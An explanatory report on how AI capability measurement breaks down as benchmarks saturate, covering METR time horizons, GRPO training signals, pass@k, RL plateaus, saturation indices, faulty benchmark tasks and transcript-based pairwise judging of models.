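Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could therefore place the model only at "at least 16 hours", and it warned that measurements above that length are unreliable. The true figure could have been 20 hours or 100, because nearly all the tasks were too short to distinguish between them.

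METR runs each task six times, but this reduces only the prediction noise. Attempts at the same task also tend to end the same way. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If a model reliably solved three of the five longest tasks and failed the other two, the standard error of its success rate on tasks of that length would be about 22 percentage points.

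The uncertainty had started to grow before Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The upper end of the interval for the 50% horizon is about four times the lower end for Opus 4.5 and more than eleven times for Opus 4.6. Most of the widening is at the upper end, because the suite has enough shorter tasks to rule out a low horizon but too few long ones to rule out a high one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide intervals to the near-saturation of METR's tasks and adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

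The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, is still well within the range of the suite. Its interval widened much less, from a factor of 5 to a factor of about 6. Requiring higher reliability is therefore one way to keep using a test whose longest tasks have become too easy, although it measures something slightly different. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon is less than one and a half times as long, and the intervals for the 80% horizon overlap a great deal.

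Other task suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, reports that GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating its suite, so the model's horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. This suite reaches its limit at much shorter task lengths than METR's, which shows that the limit depends on the tasks in the suite rather than on a fixed number of hours.

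### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of human time also adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. He reanalysed the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks with item response theory, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time.

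A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose ability grew at a constant rate would seem to improve faster in the flat region and more slowly after it. Accounting for this when looking for a change of pace in these curves requires estimates of difficulty from the models' own answers as well as human times.

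The choice of tasks has a similar effect. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. According to METR (2026), the doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Shifts like these are the reason to run the old and new tests side by side when a developer changes tests partway through training.

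### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

The direct remedy is to add harder tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original horizon measurements took people 8 hours or less, and METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer ones. In the full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

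The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still followed an exponential trend, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one of these, they had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

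That result is at the bottom of the scale, so early progress on such tasks will show only if the test gives partial credit, such as a rating of each design, or includes easier tasks of the same kind.

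## Pass rates during reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a saturated test can mislead the developer, but it doesn't affect what the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the scores are the training signal. Developers often use reinforcement learning after pretraining, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely.

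"Better" here means better than the model's other answers to the same problem. In GRPO, the method behind most of the work below, each answer gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the group is all the answers to one problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. These are the advantages in a group of eight:

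| Right answers | Mean reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | None in the group |

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that solves a problem with probability p produces a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This probability is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 90%, and less than 8% when p is 99%. So when a problem set saturates, the model learns little from it, and its pass rate is no longer a useful measure of progress. The model also learns little from very hard problems, since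 a 1% pass rate produces a mixed group less than 8% of the time.

### Why the average training reward can mislead

The training method in *DAPO* (2025) deals with this through dynamic sampling, which requires every group to contain at least one right and one wrong answer. The system draws more problems than it needs, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes. The extra answers take compute, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes. If a quarter of the groups are mixed, the model has to attempt about four problems for each one it trains on.

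This filtering makes the average reward a poor measure of progress. With groups of eight, every remaining group has between one and seven right answers, so the average reward can't go below 12.5% or above 87.5%. The next table assumes for simplicity that the model has the same pass rate on every problem.

| True pass rate | Average reward in the groups kept | Share of groups discarded |
|---|---|---|
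| 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% |
| 2% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 90% | 82% | 43% |
| 99% | 87% | 92% |

The average reward hardly changes when a pass rate near zero rises twentyfold, or when a model with a pass rate near 100% eliminates nine tenths of its remaining errors. The share of discarded groups shows both changes much more clearly, provided the developer counts all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

The average can even fall while the model improves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, dropped uniform groups without replacing them, and also permanently removed any problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%. Both steps led to better final performance. But suppose a pool of 1,000 problems follows the second rule:

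| Problems | Number | Earlier pass rate | Later pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 80% | 95% |
| Medium | 400 | 40% | 60% |
| Hard | 200 | 5% | 15% |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 49% | 65% |
| Problems still in training | 1,000, then 600 | 49% | 45% |

The model got better at every kind of problem, but its average pass rate on the remaining problems fell by 4 points because the easy ones were no longer in the pool. To avoid this, Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 randomly chosen problems from training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, generating 16 answers per problem.

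### One success in many attempts, or many in a row

Repeated answers to the same problem also allow a developer to measure more than the average pass rate. One common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. For a single problem with pass rate p and independent attempts, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The true p is unknown, and inserting the observed pass rate gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator instead uses n answers, of which c are right, and calculates what share of all possible sets of k answers contains a right one:

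estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 right answers out of 10, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Inserting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%.

At the top of the scale, the probability that k attempts in a row all succeed, p^k, is more informative:

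| Pass rate | pass@8 | pass@64 | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | Almost never |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | Almost never |
| 50% | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A model with a 2% pass rate almost always fails a single attempt, but it will usually find a right answer within 64. As the pass rate rises from 90% to 99%, pass@8 stays near 100%, while the chance of ten successes in a row rises from 35% to 90%. That increase matters when a model has to carry out ten similar steps without a mistake.

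Neither measure adds information to the record of right and wrong answers, and both magnify errors in the estimated pass rate along with real changes. They also have to be calculated for each problem before averaging. If a model always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average pass rate is 90%. Its chance of ten successes in a row on a randomly chosen problem is also 90%, but calculating that chance from the average pass rate would give 35%.

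### Does this training add abilities?

pass@k is central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

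An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Pass rate on problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@8 | 49% | 50% |
| Average pass@64 | 86% | 53% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on A and almost removed its ability to solve B. The gain on A mostly affects pass@1, and the loss on B mostly affects pass@64. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models more likely to choose solutions they could already produce, but reduces the range of problems they can solve. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers and can pick up new ways of reasoning.

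A high pass@k can come from guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. In five of six clear AIME cases, the original model had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of those successes, but six questions are a small sample. Guessing is less of a concern for programming results, because a random program hardly ever passes all its tests.

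Other studies have reached different conclusions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which longer training increased the range of problems a model could solve, and another in which marking the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison. Its own experiments, on Qwen and Gemma models, had mixed results. Most often, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue's group had found. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

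Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort 16 answers to each of 240 questions by strategy. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may still have been able to use those strategies, since one that it used 2% of the time would be missing from 72% of samples of 16 answers.

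They prove, for a simplified model of the training, that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. So a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability, and a lower one doesn't prove that training can only refine old ones. Pass@1024 still measures what the model can find within 1,024 attempts, which matters in practice. Testing whether training creates new abilities requires problems on which the original model's success rate is as close to zero as anyone can measure.

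### Hundreds of steps with almost no reward

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such problems for the DELTA benchmark. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small new programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject the rest.

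The starting 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 HAS test problems in 128 attempts each. If that means no success in 12,800 attempts, its average pass rate was probably below about 0.02%. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress, as expected when every attempt in every group fails.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of automatic tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and the model could now learn from that reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

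A tiny success rate is enough because each step used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 problems. At a success rate of 0.01%, a correct program appears about once in 13 steps, and at 0.1% at least one appears in just over half of all steps. Each correct program has a large advantage because the other 15 answers in its group are wrong. The success rate could therefore have grown from 0.01% to almost 1% during the plateau, a hundredfold change that would look flat on a chart running from zero to 100%. A logarithmic scale, or a count of attempts per success as in PassUntil, would show this growth.

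Sun's group calls the jump grokking, but unlike the network that learned modular addition, this model failed even on its training problems until the jump. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) also reports such plateaus and jumps, and proposes a theory to explain them based on how the gradients change during training.

Besides partial credit, training first on easier Manufactoria families also raised the pass rate from near zero, but only if one of those families, like HAS, involved matching colour patterns. A family of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers didn't help. Reusing earlier correct programs made the jump in pass rate happen sooner but slowed later improvement. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump happen sooner, but it made training less stable.

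A long plateau may never end in a jump. On a harder family, PREPEND, the partial-credit score also rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Partial credit on HAS had stalled early too, so a developer could not have told from the partial-credit curves alone which of the two families the model would eventually learn.

HAS is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not practically do before. It doesn't directly contradict the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, because training on HAS included partial credit, which gives the model information that their reward for correct answers only leaves out. A second DELTA experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, used only a right-or-wrong reward, and success jumped to about 70% near step 200, although the starting model could already solve some of the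 easiest problems. The new skill carried over to moderately harder simulations and to new combinations of features, but success stayed near zero on unusual cases such as perfectly repeating paths.

Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking problems with a pass@k of zero, because a few hard problems barely affect the average of a large mixed set.

### Forecasting the final level

When the curve is already rising, a developer may want to know where it will stop. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the pass rate on their 1,000 held-out problems:

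R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of compute, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the pass rate at which the curve flattens. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest, with a final pass rate of 64.5%. Leaving out different parts of the early data hardly changed the fit. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a final pass rate of 100%, which was clearly wrong.

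With the fitted values for this run (C_mid of 10,909 and B of 1.70), the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, where the fitted data ended, and would reach 98% by 100,000. The standard runs, which were fitted on data up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 16,000, had made 90% of their total gain by the end of the fitted data. The forecasts correctly predicted the plateau, but the data behind them already included most of the bend leading to it.

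A forecast from well before the midpoint is much harder. While C is small compared with C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B

so doubling the total gain has almost the same effect as a suitable change in C_mid. The two invented runs below both have B = 1.7. The first will gain 30 points in total and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours. The second will gain 60, with its midpoint at about 15,000.

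| GPU-hours | Gain so far, first run | Gain so far, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 3,000 | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 10,000 | 15 points | 20 points |
| 30,000 | 26 points | 46 points |
| 100,000 | 29 points | 58 points |

At 3,000 GPU-hours the two runs differ by 0.2 points, which is within the noise of such a test, but one will eventually gain twice as much as the other. No fitting method can predict each run's final level from data points that are the same for both.

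The run also has to remain stable. At the usual batch size, Khatri and colleagues found that training typically broke down when 10 to 15% of answers were cut off for being too long. One of their early recipes broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a curve fitted before then could not have predicted. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly the first pass through the problems, out of the fit because early results often departed from the S shape. Even among stable runs with the same settings, the fitted final levels varied by about 1.5 points in either direction, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as uncertain.

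A very close sigmoid fit is weak evidence that the predicted plateau exists. Cheng and colleagues fitted the first 200 steps of two runs with both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no plateau. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off, closer to the sigmoid's prediction. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less so for individual programming and planning tests.

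Held-out problems from the same collection as the training data can also make progress look better than it is. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw the pass rate on these problems keep rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. Runs with larger batches learned more slowly but avoided this early stall. A developer who compared the two batch sizes early in training, using only the held-out problems, could have chosen the worse one.

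### Curves that were still rising: PRISM

In *PRISM* (2026), Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues studied models that had been trained on about 27 billion extra tokens, including mathematics, code and science, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Many scores were still rising after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, although they fluctuated between checkpoints. Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters) kept improving late in the run on two programming benchmarks, and Mistral Small (24 billion) did so on one of these and on a set of competition mathematics problems.

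Without the extra stage, most of the models stayed near zero on AIME problems throughout reinforcement learning. Granite nevertheless improved on MATH500, a set of 500 easier mathematics problems, and on programming. Someone who tracked only AIME would have concluded that Granite was learning nothing.

The size of the late gains is less certain than their direction. In their main comparison of training recipes, Runwal and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores fluctuated with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 3 points above the average by luck. The best Granite run gained 3.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.9 on AIME 2025, so choosing the best checkpoint could account for much of these gains, though less if they chose it by its average over several benchmarks.

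The same run gained 24 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which is far too much to explain in this way. But some of the gains on that test may come from learning the answer format. Mistral Small, for example, gained 28 points after starting at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Runwal and colleagues also followed programming problems that Granite had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, and its pass rate on them rose steadily. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% has a 44% chance of producing 16 failures, so some of these were probably solvable from the start. This can explain a pass rate above zero when the model tries again, but not a continuing rise. These problems were part of the training set, though, so the rise doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones.

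AIME 2026 was a better check because it appeared after all the training runs had finished, so leaked answers could not have raised the scores. Granite and Mistral Small both improved on it over the course of reinforcement learning. But it has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so it is better for confirming a general rise than for showing whether the last hundred steps still helped.

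## Measuring capability after a benchmark is saturated

New tests such as AIME 2026 avoid leaked answers for a while, but they also stop being useful once the best models all score about the same. Akhtar and colleagues call such a test saturated only if those scores are also near the ceiling. Otherwise the test is stagnated, and the scores may be close together because current models share a weakness, the test is noisy, or some items are faulty. A new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

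If a benchmark is sound, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. It becomes a problem when models still differ in ways that matter and the benchmark can't measure those differences.

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks. Most came from the reports that major developers publish with their models, and the team added others to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. For each benchmark they took the five highest scores on a public leaderboard and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the noise:

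SE of difference = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and n is the number of items. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large tests don't get tiny standard errors. The index is close to 1 when the gap between s₁ and s₅ is small compared with the noise, and they call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

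| Test | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 |

The claim that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks are saturated is based on the 29 that had an index of at least 0.7. Of those, 14 reached 0.9.

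However, the index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, not how close they are to the benchmark's real ceiling, because it uses the highest observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leaders score only about 79%, so it is a better example of stagnation than of saturation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have plenty of room for improvement.

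The count also depends heavily on the choice of √n. With the usual standard error, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14 instead of 0.92, even though its top five models would still be too close to tell apart by the 1.96 convention. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated every index with n instead of √n, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

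A developer also can't assume that a benchmark saturated on a leaderboard is saturated for their own training run. A test that no longer separates the five best models in the world may still work well for comparing checkpoints of a much smaller model.

### Which tests saturate

Akhtar and colleagues compared the index with the properties of each test. When they considered all the properties together, age and number of items had the most consistent effects. Older tests were more saturated, and tests with more items were less saturated.

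The share of saturated benchmarks rose modestly with age, from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Developers may converge on similar scores because they have tuned their models against the same fixed questions for years. The data are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it.

The effect of test size follows partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. A test with 50,000 items and the same top five scores as MATH-500 would have an index of 0.42 instead of 0.92. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but the lower index doesn't show that larger tests stay difficult for longer.

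Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests that keep their answers private were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 tests were private, though, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable benefit. Tests with free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests seemed less saturated than English ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49.

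Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, which suggests that careful design helps. Tests with documented faults were more saturated than those without, but they were also older, so people had had more time to find the faults.

### Ceilings that come from faulty tests

Faulty tasks can cause a benchmark's scores to plateau. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

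The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the automatic tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.
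- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- The other seven tasks had various other faults.

If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the maximum possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. A curve that seemed to be slowing with almost a fifth of the test still to solve may have been close to that maximum.

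But models sometimes passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 that GPT-5.2 solved. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 referred in its written reasoning to the software version that introduced it. The tasks come from public code repositories, so models can learn the fixes during training.

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce specific details of some original fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word.

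Faulty tasks and leaked answers together make the score hard to interpret. A score of 80.9% means about 405 solved tasks. If none of these are among the 82 faulty tasks, the model has solved 97% of the sound ones, but if 31 are faulty tasks that it passed from memory, it has solved 89%. Within a training run, a late rise in the score could mean that the model has become better at programming or that it has now been trained on the relevant repositories.

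Keeping problems unpublished reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't prevent errors in the problems themselves. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that can take specialist mathematicians hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and contains 338 problems.

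On such a difficult test, faulty problems are easy to mistake for hard ones. If a third of the problems had wrong answer keys, models clustered at 65% would seem to have stalled far below the ceiling, even though they had solved nearly every problem with a correct key.

Replacement tests need the same scrutiny. After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later also found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

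### Looking at how models reach correct answers

When good new tests aren't available, a developer can try to learn more from the old one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, investigates whether a model's capability can be inferred from its correct answers. The evidence comes from transcripts, which record the model's reasoning, tool use and everything else it wrote while solving a task, along with what the tools returned.

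Checking such predictions requires knowing each model's real ability, so the researchers simulated saturation with existing models and tests. They grouped models by the half-year of their release, then used models with known abilities from one half-year as references to predict the abilities of eight target models from the next. The main results cover 16 targets, from late 2025 and early 2026.

An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods used up to 100 of these items in each subject, across four difficulty levels. They used only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, because otherwise a method could have predicted ability by counting mistakes, which isn't possible when a test is fully saturated.

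The researchers used item response theory to estimate true ability from the remaining, harder items. They kept each item's difficulty fixed so that abilities from different half-years were on the same scale. They estimated ability separately for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, combining several benchmarks of different difficulty in each subject.

The table compares four methods with a baseline that uses only the saturated scores. Because those scores are all the same, the baseline can only predict that every new model is as good as the average reference model. The table gives each method's mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true ability.

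| Method | All subjects | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Simple text features, such as length and words of doubt | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Absolute scoring: a language model rates each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
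| Pairwise judging: a language model compares two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had an error 5.3 times lower than the baseline. Its typical error was about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. With all subjects combined, it was also the only method that did significantly better than the baseline on a statistical test that penalises overconfident predictions. When each subject was tested separately, its advantage was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

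The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year. On the study's overall ability scale, the average coding model rose from about 0.3 in late 2025 to 1.3 in early 2026. Ignoring this rise probably caused most of the baseline's error for the early-2026 models. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

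Detecting that the new models were better as a group is different from detecting which of them were better than others. The coding abilities of the early-2026 models had a variance of about 0.11, so predicting the group's average for every model would have given a mean squared error of about 0.11. Pairwise judging had about the same error for those models. For the late-2025 models, the variance was about 0.62 and the error of pairwise judging was only 0.17, so it did distinguish between individual models. These comparisons are approximate because the study measured true ability on the harder items alone, but they suggest that pairwise judging works better for large differences than for small ones.

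### From comparisons to an ability estimate

Pairwise judging turns a series of choices into a number in four steps:

1. Give a language model, the judge, a task and two correct transcripts, and have it decide which came from the more capable model. Repeat with the transcripts in the opposite order, in case the judge favours the first or second position.
2. Do this for pairs of reference models, whose abilities are known. Fit a slope k that relates the judge's choices to the difference in ability.
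3. Compare each target model with every reference model, and use k to convert the results into estimates of the target's ability.
4. Take a weighted average of these estimates, pulled slightly towards the average ability of the reference models.

If the judge prefers the target in w of n comparisons with a reference model of ability θ_ref, the estimate from that reference is

θ = θ_ref + (1/k) · ln( (w + 1) / (n − w + 1) )

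For example, suppose the judge prefers the target in 30 of 40 comparisons, k is 0.8 and the reference has an ability of 0.5. The logarithm is 1.04, and dividing it by k gives 1.3, so the target's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8.

This measure has a ceiling too. If the judge preferred the target in all 40 comparisons, the formula would place the target 4.6 units above the reference, and an even better model could not get a higher estimate from the same comparisons. Including strong reference models helps avoid this, and in the study, removing the strongest ones did much more harm than removing the weakest.

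In one of the study's examples, two models correctly answered a multiple-choice physics question. The weaker model (gpt-oss-20b) relied on a standard result, while the stronger one (GLM-5.2) derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 because of the derivation, whichever transcript came first. When the same judge rated the transcripts separately, it gave both a 6 out of 10, so absolute scoring did not distinguish the models on this question.

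However, GLM-5.2's derivation contained a small mistake, which the judge failed to detect in any of its four verdicts. The judge had rewarded the presence of a derivation rather than its correctness. A model that learned to write longer explanations could look more capable than it is. Length alone doesn't explain the results, since the simple text features, which included length, predicted ability much less well. But biases of this kind may explain why judging more items sometimes made the predictions worse.

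### Which parts of a transcript matter

Removing the first, middle or last third of the transcripts made little difference to pairwise judging in most subjects, so the useful information is spread throughout. The main exception was cybersecurity, where removing the last third raised the error by 0.43.

The type of content mattered more:

| Subject | Error with complete transcripts | Error without reasoning | Error without tool use |
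|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | No tool use |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | No tool use |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The errors with complete transcripts differ slightly from those in the earlier table because this experiment used fewer items. The increase in mathematics could be due to chance. Removing the model's messages made no significant difference in any subject.

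Tool use made up about half of the text in both coding and cybersecurity. Removing it changed nothing in coding but increased the error fourfold in cybersecurity, so the amount of text doesn't explain which parts are informative.

The result for reasoning is a practical problem because many companies hide their models' reasoning from users. The researchers tested six such models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning removed for all of them, and pairwise judging still beat the baseline for every one. They didn't repeat this test in the other subjects.

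### Where the predictions failed

Pairwise judging failed worst in early 2025, on the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In mathematics, its mean squared error was 0.24 for the three targets that didn't reason this way and 6.20 for the five that did. The judge, a model from late 2024, underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. For that half-year as a whole, pairwise judging did worse than the baseline, with an error of 3.97 compared with 3.41.

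Confusion of the judge by the long reasoning text could explain only part of the error. When the researchers removed that text, the error fell only to 3.37, and with five models this drop could be chance. Something else about the new models had also changed the relationship between how a correct answer looks and the capability of the model that wrote it.

The method needs recent reference models. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the previous six months and 10.39 with references from 2023. Even with recent references, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten mathematics and science comparisons going back to early 2024.

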